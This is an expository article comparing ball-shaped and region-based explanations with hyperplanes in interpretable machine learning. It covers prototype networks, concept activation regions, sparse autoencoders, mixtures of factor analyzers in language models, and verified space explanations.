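Each pair of a blue and a red example gives one such condition. Standard linear programming methods can solve them all in polynomial time, meaning the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the amount of data.

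Yes-or-no data are harder. Suppose each example is a patient's record, with a 1 for every symptom present and a 0 for every symptom absent. The distance between two records is the number of symptoms on which they differ. Eiben and colleagues require the centre to be such a record. With a centre of fever and cough and a radius of 1, a patient with fever, cough and a rash is inside, because only the rash differs. A patient with fever and a rash is outside, because both the cough and the rash differ.

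Deciding whether a separating sphere of this kind exists is NP-complete, even if there are only two red records or only two blue ones. Nobody knows a polynomial-time method for any NP-complete problem, and most computer scientists believe that none exists. The problem is hard because the centre must be a possible patient. If the centre may contain fractions, linear programming still works, because the number of differences between records of zeros and ones equals their squared distance. But the centre might then have a value of 0.4 for fever, which no patient's record could contain.

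Eiben and colleagues consider an explanation concise if its centre contains few ones, and the data concise if no record contains many. They argue that users will probably ignore an explanation that relies on too many features. The table shows how the difficulty depends on the number of ones in the centre and the maximum number in any record.

| Restriction | Difficulty |
|---|---|
| No record has more than three ones | Polynomial time |
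| No record has more than four ones | NP-complete |
| The centre has at most k ones | Polynomial for any fixed k, but the power grows with k |
| The centre has at most k ones and each record at most m | Running time proportional to mᵏ times the size of the data |

The third row describes a search through all the short centres. With 100 possible symptoms, about 167,000 centres have at most three ones, and about 1.27 billion have at most six. Eiben and colleagues give strong theoretical evidence that no method can avoid this kind of growth, even when only one record is red or only one is blue.

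If the records are short too, a better method starts with an empty centre and looks for a blue record that is no closer to it than some red record. The program can correct this only by adding to the centre a symptom that the blue record has and the red one lacks. There are at most m such symptoms, and the program tries each in turn, adding at most k symptoms altogether. With m = 5 and k = 3, it tries at most 125 sequences of choices, however many symptoms the database covers.

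An exact explanation of the form "like this patient" is therefore practical to find when both the records and the explanation are short. Otherwise, a computer may need a very long time to find one, although these results concern the worst case and real data may be easier. Hyperplanes seem easier to find, since linear programming finds them for both kinds of data. But the comparison is uneven because the hyperplane may have fractional weights and use every feature.

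### How a prototype network recognises a bird

Distances between lists of pixel values are of little use for photographs, because shifting a bird slightly to one side changes thousands of pixels. Chen and colleagues' network, ProtoPNet, measures distances in a latent space instead. They trained it to recognise 200 species of birds.

A convolutional network, the standard kind for images, first converts the photograph into a 7-by-7 grid. Each of the 49 cells contains 128, 256 or 512 numbers that describe one patch of the picture. ProtoPNet also has ten prototypes for each species, 2,000 in all, and each prototype is a list of the same length as a cell. The network calculates the squared distance d² from every cell to every prototype and converts it into a similarity score:

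log((d² + 1) / (d² + ε))

The small constant ε keeps the score finite when the distance is zero. For each prototype, the network keeps only the highest of the 49 scores, which measures how strongly that part is present anywhere in the picture.

The classifier then adds up the weighted scores for each species. At the start of training, a prototype's score counts with full weight for its own species and with half that weight against every other species. Training then adjusts these weights. In Chen and colleagues' example, a photograph of a clay-coloured sparrow scores 3.954 for a prototype of that species' head and 1.447 for a prototype of a Brewer's sparrow's head. If ε is negligible, these scores correspond to distances of about 0.14 and 0.55.

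The training procedure replaces each prototype with the nearest patch from a training photograph of the same species, so that people can see it. The network can then display the matching patches side by side. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), a survey of the field, gives the resulting explanation that the bird is a clay-coloured sparrow "because its head looks like that prototypical head" and because its wing bars look like the prototypical wing bars.

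ProtoPNet's second half is a variant of a radial basis function network, with a logarithm in place of the exponential. Each prototype has a centre but no learned radius, so defining a ball requires choosing a threshold for the similarity score. For example, the patches that score above 3 form a ball of radius 0.23. This ball lies in a latent space with at least 128 dimensions, and the corresponding set of pictures in pixel space could have any shape. Training also moves the patches towards prototypes of their own species and away from the others, so the network learns a space in which balls work well.

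The final decision surface need not be curved, even in latent space. If there are two species with one prototype each, and a picture has only one patch, the starting weights give both species equal votes when the patch is equally far from the two prototypes, and that boundary is a hyperplane.

The few prototypes that a user sees do not determine the classification on their own either, because the others also contribute to the class scores. *Formal Abductive Latent Explanations for Prototype-Based Networks* (2025) uses spheres to limit what the others could contribute. A patch's distance from one prototype places it on a sphere around that prototype, and its distance from a second narrows its position to the intersection of two spheres. This limits how close the patch can be to the remaining prototypes, and therefore how they can affect the scores. The procedure adds distances to the explanation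 until no other class can score highest.

*Beyond $L_2$* (Soria, Grastien and colleagues, 2026) extends this method to networks that use cosine similarity, which compares the directions of two vectors and ignores their lengths. The paper cites evidence that prototype networks achieved their best accuracy mainly by switching to cosine similarity. If all vectors have length 1, the patches that are similar enough to a prototype form a cap on a sphere. A hyperplane can cut off the same cap, so a standard neuron with the prototype as its weights can make the comparison.

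### When close does not mean alike

The explanation "this looks like that" holds only if patches that are close in latent space also look alike to people. Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021), in *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, tested this assumption in both directions, using ProtoPNets trained with three different convolutional networks on the same bird images.

In the first experiment, researchers took correctly classified photographs and added noise designed to move a prototype's match from one part of the image to another. The noise was too faint to see, changing no pixel value by more than 8 on a scale of 255. One prototype of a bird's head had matched the head in the photograph, but after the noise was added it matched the stomach with an even higher score. The network still named the right species and computed its distances correctly, but its explanation made no sense to a person.

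In the second experiment, Hoffmann and colleagues used ordinary JPEG compression instead of specially designed noise. They heavily compressed the training photographs of 100 of the 200 species, then showed the trained networks compressed and uncompressed versions of the same test photographs. The two versions look almost identical, but the similarity scores dropped sharply for the uncompressed ones. The networks had apparently learned to use traces of compression to recognise these species, even though the explanations pointed to parts of birds.

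As Hoffmann and colleagues acknowledge, the first result is not very surprising, because many kinds of neural networks are sensitive to noise. The second is more worrying because datasets assembled from several sources can easily contain such differences. People will notice an absurd match in bird photographs, but they may miss one in medical images, where they might hope to learn something from the network. Neither experiment counts against spheres in particular, because the fault lies in the layers that convert pictures into latent vectors, and a hyperplane in the same latent space would have the same problem.

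### Repairs

Hoffmann and colleagues found that training on altered or deliberately disturbed images makes the matches more stable but somewhat reduces accuracy. A later network, PIP-Net, uses a similar idea in training. It receives two altered versions of each image and learns to assign matching patches to the same prototype (Schlinge, Meinert and Atzmueller, 2025, *Comprehensive Evaluation of Prototype Neural Networks*). But each PIP-Net prototype is one output of the convolutional network rather than a stored vector, so there is no centre around which to draw a ball.

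Schlinge and colleagues also provide ways to measure the problem. Some of their 22 measures record how far the similarity scores and their locations shift after slight changes in brightness, colour, noise and compression. They criticise the usual method of highlighting the matching part of a photograph, which enlarges the 7-by-7 grid to the size of the picture. The method assumes that each cell describes only the area beneath it, but the network may have used a wider area.

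Other repairs change how prototypes are chosen. In *Interpretable Image Classification via Non-parametric Part Prototype Learning*, Zhu, Fan and colleagues (2025) noticed that several prototypes of a species often cover the same part. In their example, three of the four strongest matches are near a bird's wing, and none shows its legs or tail. They divide each species' image patches into clusters of about equal size and use the average of each cluster as a prototype. The prototypes then cover more of the bird. However, an average may not match any real patch, so users see only the closest real patch.

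A single prototype can also mix different features, such as a throat and a head. *Personalized Interpretability* (Michalski, Wróbel and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that lets users sort such a prototype's patches into two groups, then copies the prototype and trains each copy on one group. The program can also propose the groups by looking for separate clusters of similar patches. Patches that activate the same prototype can belong to several distinct clusters, which undermines the idea that a prototype is one ball around one typical example.

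*Engram Memory Network* (2026) addresses the visual mismatch by selecting prototypes to suit each input. On five datasets, its prototypes resembled the inputs 17.06% more closely on average than those of the best earlier network. This figure comes from two automatic measures of visual similarity, because collecting human judgements was not feasible. Both measures compare images in a neural network's latent space, so they may share some of the weakness they are supposed to detect.

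*From Image Latent Space to Fuzzy Rules* (2026) uses words, on a scale from low to high, to grade how similar a patch of a digestive tract image is to each prototype. These grades are easier to read than distances in hundreds of dimensions. However, the method divides each distance by the sum of the distances to all the prototypes, so "high" means that the patch is close to a prototype relative to the others, rather than inside a ball of fixed size around it. The grades also depend on distances in the latent space, which may not match the similarities a doctor sees.

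### Four parameters instead of 1,218

If the measurements themselves mean something to people, a classifier can use balls without a latent space. Aldroubi (2026), in *Partition of Unity Neural Networks for Interpretable Classification with Explicit Class Regions*, gives each class except the last a gate, a function q of the input with values between 0 and 1. For a ball, the gate is

q(x) = g(s(r − ||x − c||))

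where g is an S-shaped function and s sets how sharp the edge is. With r = 1 and s = 5, the gate is 0.92 at a distance of 0.5 from the centre, 0.5 on the sphere and 0.08 at a distance of 1.5. A different formula produces an ellipsoid, which can be longer in some directions than in others. Another produces a shell, the region between an inner and an outer surface.

The gates divide the probability among the classes in order. The first class receives q₁, the second receives (1 − q₁)q₂, and so on. The last class receives whatever remains, so the probabilities always add up to 1. In one example with handwritten digits, the gate for 2 was 0.31, the gate for 3 was 0.37 and the gate for 7 was 1, while the other gates up to 7 were close to zero. This gives 0.31 for a 2, 0.69 × 0.37 = 0.26 for a 3, and the remaining 0.43 for a 7. A reader can see which classes besides the winning one received substantial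 probability.

Aldroubi compared gates of various shapes with standard networks that had two hidden layers of 32 neurons.

| Dataset | Standard network | Shape of the gates | Accuracy with shapes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two concentric circles | 98.6%, 1,218 parameters | Spherical shell, 4 parameters | 98.9% |
| Concentric rings | 100%, 1,251 parameters | Spherical shells, 8 parameters | 100% |
| Two interlocking half-moons | 100%, 1,218 parameters | Wavy shell, 24 parameters | 98.6% |
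| Iris flowers | 93.3%, 1,315 parameters | Ellipsoids, 20 parameters | 95.3% |

The largest reduction, 304-fold on the concentric circles, depends on comparison with a standard network far larger than the task requires. Three standard neurons facing in directions 120 degrees apart, with negative sums replaced by zero, are nearly enough. The sum of their outputs is constant along a regular hexagon, which can fit between the two circles. Such a network has 13 parameters, so the shell's real advantage is closer to threefold. On the iris data, the ellipsoids' lead of two percentage points amounts to three flowers in the full set of 150.

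The parameter savings also depend on knowing the shape of the data in advance. The program that generated the first dataset placed its points around two circles, and Aldroubi supplied a circular gate. He says that the method saves parameters when the chosen geometry matches the data. These savings show that the assumed shape suited the data, and a well-chosen flat boundary would be just as economical for two classes that a line can separate.

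Having few parameters can still help a reader. Four numbers, two for the centre and two for the radii, describe the whole classifier for the circles, and anyone can draw it. The classifier for the half-moons has 24 parameters, a small fraction of the standard network's 1,218, but they include the coefficients of sine and cosine waves that bend the boundary, and few people could picture the shape from the numbers. A plot would help, but the standard network's boundary is just as easy to plot in two dimensions.

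A decision surface can have a readable shape without having a typical example at its centre. In the circles dataset, the points lie around the outlines, so the centre of the inner circle resembles no member of its class. The outer class has no centre, because it consists of whatever the gate rejects. An ellipsoid around a cluster of iris flowers is better suited to comparison with a typical example, because its centre can match the measurements of a plausible flower.

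Aldroubi did not test whether people understand the shapes, and he recommends them mainly for data with a low or moderate number of dimensions. He used neural networks as the gates for handwritten digits and for CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. The CIFAR-100 version was 70.7% accurate, compared with 71.8% for a standard network with slightly fewer parameters than its 6.0 million.

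## The case for regions instead of directions inside trained networks

Aldroubi chose balls, shells and ellipsoids before training. Most networks consist of standard neurons, and explaining such a network after training requires finding where a concept, such as stripes on an animal, lies in its latent spaces. Researchers usually describe a concept as a direction along which it grows stronger, perpendicular to a hyperplane that separates examples with the concept from those without it. Several research groups have argued since 2022 that a region describes many concepts better, because the examples may lie in separate clusters or along a curve.

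### Stripes in two corners

Crabbé and van der Schaar (2022), in *Concept Activation Regions*, consider a network that sorts pictures into tigers, zebras, lions and cows. Its last layer scores each class with a standard neuron, so the boundary between any two classes in the preceding latent space is a hyperplane. To classify well, the network has to arrange that space so that hyperplanes can separate the classes. The training labels don't include stripes, so nothing in training requires that a hyperplane can separate pictures with stripes from pictures without them.

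Suppose the latent space has two dimensions and the classes cluster at the corners of a square, with tigers at (1, 1), zebras at (−1, −1), lions at (1, −1) and cows at (−1, 1). Straight lines can separate the four classes, but no single line separates the striped animals from the lions and cows, because tigers and zebras are at opposite corners. A single hypersphere neuron, whose boundary in two dimensions is a circle, can't separate them either. The four corners lie on a circle, and a second circle can enclose only one unbroken arc of it, so enclosing both tigers and zebras would also enclose the lions or the cows. A region in two pieces, one around the tigers and one around the zebras, can describe stripes.

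Crabbé and van der Schaar define such a region by how close a point is to known examples. For a point h in the latent space, they calculate a concept density:

ρ(h) = average of κ(h, p) over examples p with the concept − average of κ(h, n) over examples n without it

The function κ measures closeness. In their main experiments it is exp(−β||h − p||²), the formula a radial basis neuron uses. With β = 1 and one example at each corner of the square, the density is 0.48 at the tiger's corner, 0.23 halfway from there to the middle, zero along both axes, and −0.48 at the lion's corner. The positive region consists of the tiger's and zebra's quadrants.

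Calculating the density means comparing each new point with every stored example. To save time, Crabbé and van der Schaar fit a support vector classifier, which keeps only the examples that help determine the boundary and gives each a weight. The concept activation region is the side of the boundary where the concept is mostly present. In effect, the classifier is a radial basis function network with stored examples as its centres, so the region has no single centre or radius.

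They also prove that rotating or shifting the whole latent space doesn't change explanations built from distances in this way. As with the Tetris networks, flat boundaries have the same property, because the hyperplane that leaves the widest gap between two sets of examples moves with the examples.

### Counting the members of a class

Crabbé and van der Schaar tested the regions on three networks, which recognised handwritten MNIST digits, abnormal heartbeats and 200 species of birds. Human annotators had supplied the concepts, such as a loop in a digit or the colour of a bird's wing. For each concept, the researchers fitted a curved and a flat classifier in several hidden layers, using 200 examples with the concept and 200 without, and tested both on 100 new examples. The curved classifiers were substantially more accurate, especially in the last layers. The flat ones did relatively better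 in earlier layers, which have more dimensions.

They then calculated two scores for each pair of class and concept. The score for regions is the proportion of the class's examples that fall inside the concept's region. The older score, for concept activation vectors, is the proportion of the class's examples for which a small step along the vector makes the network more confident in that class. The table shows how closely each score correlated with the proportion of the class's examples that the annotators labeled as having the concept.

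| Network | Score for regions | Score for vectors |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| Heartbeats | 0.99 | 0.74 |
| Birds | 0.86 | 0.52 |

The comparison favours regions because their score measures how much a class overlaps with a concept, so any accurate concept detector will come close to the annotators' proportion. The score for vectors instead measures how sensitive the network's prediction is to the concept. Crabbé and van der Schaar point out that the vectors link American crows with yellow wings, which crows do not have. This is an error as a description of crows, but the network's confidence in "crow" might still rise slightly if the wings became yellower. Conversely, every zebra could fall inside the stripes region even if the network did not use stripes to recognise zebras. A fairer test of the geometry would compare how many of a class's examples lie on the positive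 side of the hyperplane with how many lie inside the region.

A flat boundary was enough in the paper's medical example. Crabbé and van der Schaar trained a network to predict deaths from prostate cancer, using the records of 171,942 men. Its inputs did not include the five grades that doctors use to judge how likely a tumour is to spread, but a flat classifier recognised the grades from the network's last hidden layer with 90% to 100% accuracy.

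### Units that switch on at a plane

Concept activation regions require someone to name the concept and collect examples. A sparse autoencoder can be used to find candidate concepts without this help. It is a small network that represents another network's activations (the outputs of a hidden layer) using a few active units out of many, and it is trained to reconstruct the activations accurately from those few units. Researchers then look at the inputs that activate a unit and try to name what they have in common.

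*A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) treats both human concepts and a network's units as regions of the latent space. A concept is a set of points, and a unit corresponds to the set of points at which it is active. Ideally the two sets coincide, but a unit's region can also cover several unrelated concepts.

The concepts a unit can match therefore depend on the shapes its region can take. Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025) worked out these shapes for three common designs in *Projecting Assumptions*. In the simplest, each unit is a standard neuron, active on one side of a hyperplane and zero on the other. The second, JumpReLU, raises the threshold but has the same kind of region. Either design can give a concept its own unit only if a hyperplane separates that concept from all the others. The third, TopK, keeps the k strongest units and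 sets the rest to zero. Its regions are combinations of pyramid-like wedges, which suit concepts that differ in direction from the origin but not those that differ only in distance from it.

Hindupur and colleagues cite evidence that some concepts fit none of these shapes. For example, language models arrange the days of the week in a circle, and some networks encode information in the length of a vector as well as its direction.

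They therefore designed an autoencoder called SpaDE, whose units respond to distance. Each unit i has a prototype Wᵢ in the latent space, and the outputs are

z = sparsemax(−λ||x − W₁||², −λ||x − W₂||², ...)

where λ is a scaling constant. The sparsemax function converts a list of numbers into proportions that add up to 1, and sets the lowest ones to exactly zero. If λ is 1 and an activation's squared distances from three prototypes are 0.2, 0.5 and 2, the outputs are 0.65, 0.35 and 0. SpaDE thus describes the activation as a mixture of the two nearest prototypes.

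SpaDE's regions have flat faces, so they are not balls, even though it uses distances. For each prototype closer to the input than a unit's own, SpaDE takes the difference between the two squared distances. The unit is active if the sum of these differences, multiplied by λ, is less than 1. In the example, this total is 0.3 for the second unit and 1.8 + 1.5 = 3.3 for the third, so of these two only the second is active. The faces are flat, like the boundary halfway between two examples, because the rule uses only differences between squared distances.

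If other prototypes surround a unit's own, the flat faces enclose it on all sides, so one unit can isolate a cluster that no half-space could. Hindupur and colleagues show that SpaDE can also be written exactly as a standard encoder whose weights vary across the space. SpaDE's advantage comes from enclosing a cluster, which doesn't require a curved surface.

### How well SpaDE's units match concepts

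In their first test, Hindupur and colleagues scattered points in a plane in several clusters, each representing a concept. A straight line could separate any cluster far from the origin from all the others, but could not do so for clusters near the origin. They measured how well each unit picked out a single cluster with the F1 score, which combines the proportion of the unit's active points that belong to the cluster with the proportion of the cluster's points that activate the unit. The score is 1 only if the unit activates on every point in the cluster and no others. A unit whose half-space contains exactly three clusters of equal size scores 0.5 for each of them.

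The two half-space designs scored 1 on a cluster that a line could separate but never above 0.5 on one that a line could not. SpaDE's best unit scored 1 on both, and TopK did only moderately well on either. The researchers built the data to expose this weakness, so the test confirms the geometry but doesn't show how often real concepts are arranged this way.

They next trained small language models on sentences from an artificial grammar and looked for units that matched its parts of speech. SpaDE's best units again scored perfectly, and those of the half-space designs scored lower. Finally, they trained all four designs, with 200 units each, on the activations that DINOv2, an image network, produced for pictures from ten classes. SpaDE's best units matched the classes more closely than those of the other designs. For four classes (tench, English springer, French horn and gas pump), it had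 a unit with an F1 score of 1. Other SpaDE units responded to parts of objects, such as fins, hands and dogs' snouts.

These scores describe only the best few units for each class, so they do not show how many of the 200 units a person could understand. Hindupur and colleagues do not claim that SpaDE is the best design. They say it assumes that distance separates concepts, and they acknowledge that its units may become too specialised. In the earlier test in the plane, it split one cluster in two. They also studied only concepts that exclude one another. Each picture in the DINOv2 test belongs to one of ten classes, but most pictures and sentences contain many concepts at once.

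A concept may have a usable direction even if no unit in a sparse autoencoder matches it. *Decoder-as-a-Probe* (2026) calls the hypothesis that concepts correspond to directions "largely confirmed" in language models. *From Stories to Features* (2026) built 1,036 such directions from sets of stories and used them to detect concepts in language models and to steer what the models write. As a check, it built each direction a second time from a separate half of the stories. Directions for related concepts lay close together but remained distinguishable. Someone had named and illustrated all of these concepts beforehand, whereas a sparse autoencoder has to find its concepts without labels.

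### Centroids and local directions in language models

Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026), in *From Directions to Regions*, divided the latent spaces of two small open language models, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B, into as many as 32,000 regions. They used a mixture of factor analyzers, a statistical method from the 1990s. The method assigns each activation to a region and approximates it as

x ≈ μ + z₁w₁ + z₂w₂ + ... + z₁₀w₁₀

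The centroid μ is the middle of the region. The local directions w₁ to w₁₀ are those along which activations in the region vary most, and z₁ to z₁₀ give the activation's position along them. Each region is a cloud that is densest at the centroid and stretched along the local directions, so surfaces of equal density are ellipsoids. An activation belongs to the region most likely to have produced it. The boundaries between regions would be flat if all the clouds had the same shape, but differences in shape make them curved.

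To see what the parts represent, Shafran and colleagues changed activations in the Llama model and recorded which words became more likely. In one region, moving towards the centroid promoted genre words such as "thriller", "horror" and "sitcom". One local direction promoted words about fantasy, another promoted words about television, and a third promoted words about detective stories. The centroid gave a broad theme and the local directions gave variations on it. The individual directions aren't unique, because any ten that span the same ten-dimensional space would describe the cloud equally well.

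A single region often covers only part of a concept. In the Llama model, neighbouring regions for happiness, surprise and other feelings together covered emotions. Shafran and colleagues took 670 regions, found each one's three nearest neighbours, and asked a language model how many of them shared the region's theme. At least one did for 61% of the regions, and all three did for 20%. Someone looking for "emotions" would therefore have to combine several regions.

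With the mixture of factor analyzers, the paper found that interpretable parts made up 96% of the total length of the parts that add up to an activation, compared with 29% for sparse autoencoders. Part of this gap comes from the number of parts rather than their shape. The mixture describes an activation with only two parts, the centroid and the combined local offset, while a sparse autoencoder may use many, so there are more chances for some to be uninterpretable. The tests also differed. Graduate students judged whether the local offset placed an activation among similar ones, while a language model judged whether a published description of each autoencoder unit fitted the text.

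### Do regions help to control a model?

Shafran and colleagues also intervened on the models, which tests more directly whether a description is faithful. They used a benchmark in which researchers try to find the part of an activation that carries one piece of information, such as a place's continent, then change that part and check whether the model's answer changes as it should. The table gives the accuracy for three geographical facts and for the position of the right answer in a multiple-choice question. Principal component analysis (PCA) describes all activations with one set of directions. DAS, a supervised method, learns a flat subspace from labelled examples.

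| Model and information | PCA | Sparse autoencoder | Mixture of factor analyzers | DAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, continent | 70.0% | 71.7% | 85.7% | 84.2% |
| Gemma, language | 56.0% | 58.9% | 64.0% | 69.7% |
| Gemma, country | 53.0% | 56.1% | 60.0% | 67.7% |
| Gemma, answer position | 77.9% | 64.9% | 80.2% | 92.0% |
| Llama, continent | 74.0% | 70.6% | 81.6% | 81.1% |
| Llama, language | 57.0% | 56.8% | 67.3% | 69.1% |
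| Llama, country | 54.0% | 57.6% | 62.8% | 64.1% |
| Llama, answer position | 74.3% | 65.6% | 70.5% | 91.7% |

The mixture beat the sparse autoencoder every time, but DAS was the most accurate in six of the eight rows. For this test, Shafran and colleagues fitted new mixtures to the benchmark's training examples, which gave the mixtures an advantage over a general-purpose autoencoder.

Other results in the paper make it hard to attribute the improvement to the regions. A single factor analyzer, which has one region and one set of directions, matched the mixture on the geographical facts. It reached only about 35% on the multiple-choice questions, which Shafran and colleagues take as evidence that harder problems require multiple regions. But PCA, which doesn't use multiple regions either, came within 2.3 points of the mixture on Gemma and beat it by 3.8 points on Llama. The single analyzer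 may have scored low because it had only as many directions as one region of the mixture.

Regions did better than directions at steering what a model writes. Starting from the words "I think that", Shafran and colleagues moved the activation part of the way towards one of the mixture's centroids, replacing x with (1 − α)x + αμ. With sparse autoencoders, they added a multiple of a unit's direction. Another language model rated the text for fluency and for how well it matched the intended concept. The mixture's median combined score was about twice that of the autoencoders on Gemma and about a third higher on Llama. On Gemma, the mixture's text was less fluent, averaging between 0.84 and 0.90 on a scale up to 2, compared with 0.97 and 1.00 for the autoencoders. Telling the model in the prompt which concept to discuss worked better than either method.

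Shafran and colleagues' average score fell from 0.24 to 0.12 when they added centroids to activations as if they were directions, instead of treating them as locations. A centroid therefore behaves as a location that an activation can approach, which is how people who favour spheres want to interpret a sphere's centre.

The simpler description may leave out more of the activation. Shafran and colleagues write that sparse autoencoders reconstructed activations more accurately in every setting, but their figures show this at only two of the four layers. At one layer of Llama, the mixtures had about a fifth of the autoencoder's error, and at one layer of Gemma, the largest mixture was slightly more accurate.

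### Concepts that lie along curves

Temperature and the days of the week take values in a sequence, and a cloud around a typical example describes them poorly. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, looked for such concepts in Llama-3.1-8B. A manifold is a smooth shape with few dimensions, such as a curve or a surface, inside a larger space. The researchers wrote sentences that differed in one value, such as the outdoor temperature, and compared the activations. Temperatures lay along a line, weekdays around a circle and years along a helix. Colours formed a bowl-shaped surface, with hue running around it.

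To check that the model uses these shapes, they moved activations in small steps from the average for one value to the average for the next. The model's answers changed gradually along the way, for instance from Wednesday to Thursday. This is better evidence than a plot of the points alone because it shows that positions between the known values also affect the output predictably.

A sparse autoencoder can represent such a curve in different ways. The circle of weekdays lies in a plane, so a few units whose directions span that plane could describe every day, using a different combination of strengths for each. Bhalla and colleagues call this capture. The units could also divide the circle, with one active around Monday, another around Tuesday, and so on. Or many units with overlapping ranges could cover the circle together, which the researchers call dilution.

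They trained autoencoders of five types and analysed those that explained at least 85% of the variance (how much the activations differ from one another). The autoencoders reconstructed the shapes but used many more units than the number of dimensions required. Among the units that represented years, some responded to the last digit, so they became active once every ten years, while others indicated the decade. Someone who examined one of the digit units alone might name it after its digit and not realise that it belongs to a helix of dates.

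Bhalla and colleagues recovered some of the shapes by grouping units according to how often they were active together or excluded one another. Their program found groups for temperature, colour and political bias, as well as one that nobody had looked for, which represents the degree of uncertainty in scientific measurements. They call the method a workaround because many units respond to a mixture of things, which blurs the groups.

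These results count against treating single directions as the units of explanation, but they don't favour the region-based alternatives either. Bhalla and colleagues trained SpaDE and a mixture of factor analyzers on the same model. SpaDE explained about 62% of the variance and the mixture about 55%, both below the 85% required for the main analysis.

They give a geometric reason why descriptions based on points have difficulty. They model an activation as a sum with one term for each concept present, so a sentence about a warm Tuesday gives

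x = (position on the weekday circle) + (position on the temperature line)

Directions can describe the day and the temperature separately, because contributions from different units add up. A prototype has to resemble the whole activation, so it stands for one combination of day and temperature. With seven days and ten temperatures, covering every combination takes 70 prototypes, while listing the days and temperatures separately takes only 17 values. A third concept with ten values would raise these numbers to 700 and 27.

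Bhalla and colleagues prove a limit on what prototypes can represent when concepts lie in perpendicular subspaces. For example, suppose a network represents temperatures on a line and weekdays on a circle. If every point on the line is at least 3 units from the origin, and every prototype is within 0.2 units of a possible activation, then every prototype is at least 2.8 units from the circle, so none can represent Tuesday alone. The proof doesn't apply to concepts that never occur together, which are the only kind Hindupur and colleagues tested. The proof suggests that regions are better suited to describing the values of one concept after another method has separated it from the rest.

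### Regions where the answer is certain

A region in a latent space is hard to relate to an actual patient or flower. Labbaf, Kolárik and colleagues (2025), in *Space Explanations of Neural Network Classification*, describe regions in the input space instead. Each region is defined by a space explanation, a logical formula φ such that the network is guaranteed to assign the same class to every input that satisfies φ. The formula does not have to cover every input in that class.

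Unlike earlier explanations with guarantees, a space explanation can combine measurements in a single condition. The neuron that classified irises by 3x₁ + 4x₂ − 12 provides an example. For the flower with petals 4 cm long and 1.5 cm wide, an earlier type of explanation might be that any flower with petals at least 3 cm long and 0.8 cm wide gets the same answer. This is correct, because 3 × 3 + 4 × 0.8 = 12.2, which is more than 12. But it leaves out a flower with petals 2 cm long and 2 cm wide, which gets the same answer because 3 × 2 + 4 × 2 = 14. A space explanation can use the condition 3x₁ + 4x₂ > 12, which covers both flowers.

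Labbaf and colleagues' program starts from one input, such as a patient's record. A solver proves that no input with exactly these measurements can receive a different class. A technique called Craig interpolation then extracts a broader condition from the proof. The patient's record meets this condition, and every other input that meets it receives the same class. The condition is a combination of linear inequalities, so the region it defines has flat faces, like the regions of SpaDE's units.

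Labbaf and colleagues call these explanations "more meaningful" than earlier ones, but they based the claim on properties of the regions and did not ask any users. They counted how many measurements an explanation allowed to vary instead of fixing them at the patient's values. They also checked whether one region contained another, and drew slices to see how closely the regions followed the network's decision surface. The table shows averages for a network that predicts the risk of a heart attack from 13 measurements.

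| Explanation | Measurements allowed to vary | Equations and inequalities | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixes some measurements and frees the rest | 38% | 8.1 | 0.08 seconds |
| Gives a range for each measurement | 79% | 9.3 | 0.53 seconds |
| Space explanation | 100% | 51.0 | 0.04 seconds |

The space explanations were more general by the first measure and quicker to compute, but more than five times as long as the others. The comparison of regions was inconclusive because a space explanation and a set of ranges usually overlapped without either containing the other. The program produced a larger region every time only when it started from the ranges and expanded them.

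Labbaf and colleagues acknowledge that some of their formulas are "too complicated to read". For the heart network, removing every unnecessary condition from one version of the explanations cut them from 51 inequalities to 3.8 on average, but took about 17 seconds per explanation instead of a fraction of a second. For the networks that estimate obesity levels or recognise handwritten digits, this simplification did not finish within the two-hour limit. The digit explanations each had at least 209 inequalities over 784 pixel values.

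The program can also vary just two measurements and hold the others at the patient's values. After full simplification, such an explanation of the heart network has 9.4 conditions on average and can be drawn as a region on a chart of, say, age and cholesterol. The drawing shows how the two measurements jointly affect the network's answer, which separate ranges could not show. But the explanation is guaranteed to hold only for people whose other 11 measurements exactly match the patient's.

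## The case for hyperplanes

Every inequality in a space explanation describes a hyperplane. The main argument for hyperplanes is that anyone who has the weights can tell how much each measurement counts. A standard neuron applies the same weights to every input, so a statement such as "each extra centimetre of petal width adds 4" holds everywhere in the input space.

### One more centimetre

We can compare the neuron 3x₁ + 4x₂ − 12, which is positive for *Iris versicolor*, with a circle whose output is ½(r² − ||x − c||²). The circle has radius r = 1.5 cm, and its centre c is a flower with petals 4 cm long and 1.5 cm wide. In the table, the petals are always 1.5 cm wide and only their length varies.

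| Petal length | Plane | Effect of the last centimetre | Circle | Effect of the last centimetre |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 cm | 0 | | −0.875 | |
| 3 cm | 3 | +3 | 0.625 | +1.5 |
| 4 cm | 6 | +3 | 1.125 | +0.5 |
| 5 cm | 9 | +3 | 0.625 | −0.5 |
| 6 cm | 12 | +3 | −0.875 | −1.5 |

The difference has nothing to do with additivity. A plane's output is a sum with one term for each feature, but so is a sphere's:

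½r² − ½(x₁ − c₁)² − ½(x₂ − c₂)²

A flower with petals 5 cm long and 2 cm wide gets 1.125 − 0.5 − 0.125 = 0.5, and a reader can list these contributions beside the measurements, as with a plane. Both classifiers are generalised additive models, which add up a separate function of each feature. *Additive Models Explained* (Bassan, Moshkovitz and Katz, 2025) notes that researchers commonly regard such models as interpretable.

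The sphere lacks monotonicity. A classifier is monotone if increasing a feature always moves its output in the same direction or leaves it unchanged. With a sphere, increasing a feature helps up to the centre and hurts beyond it. A bank that used a sphere to judge loan applications could therefore reject someone for earning too much.

Sometimes that is the right behaviour. The third species in the iris data, *Iris virginica*, has the longest petals, so a flower with 6 cm petals probably isn't *versicolor*. The circle rejects it, while the plane, which learned only to exclude *setosa*, gives it the highest score in the table.

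A sphere can also be monotone over the data if its centre lies beyond them. For example, if a circle is centred on an iris with petals three metres long, longer petals bring every real flower closer to the centre. But such a centre does not describe a typical flower. If the centre lies in the middle of the data, the sphere is not monotone.

### The shortest change that flips the answer

People who receive an unwelcome decision often want to know what would have changed it. For a hyperplane, the shortest change takes x to

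x − ((w·x + b) / ||w||²) w

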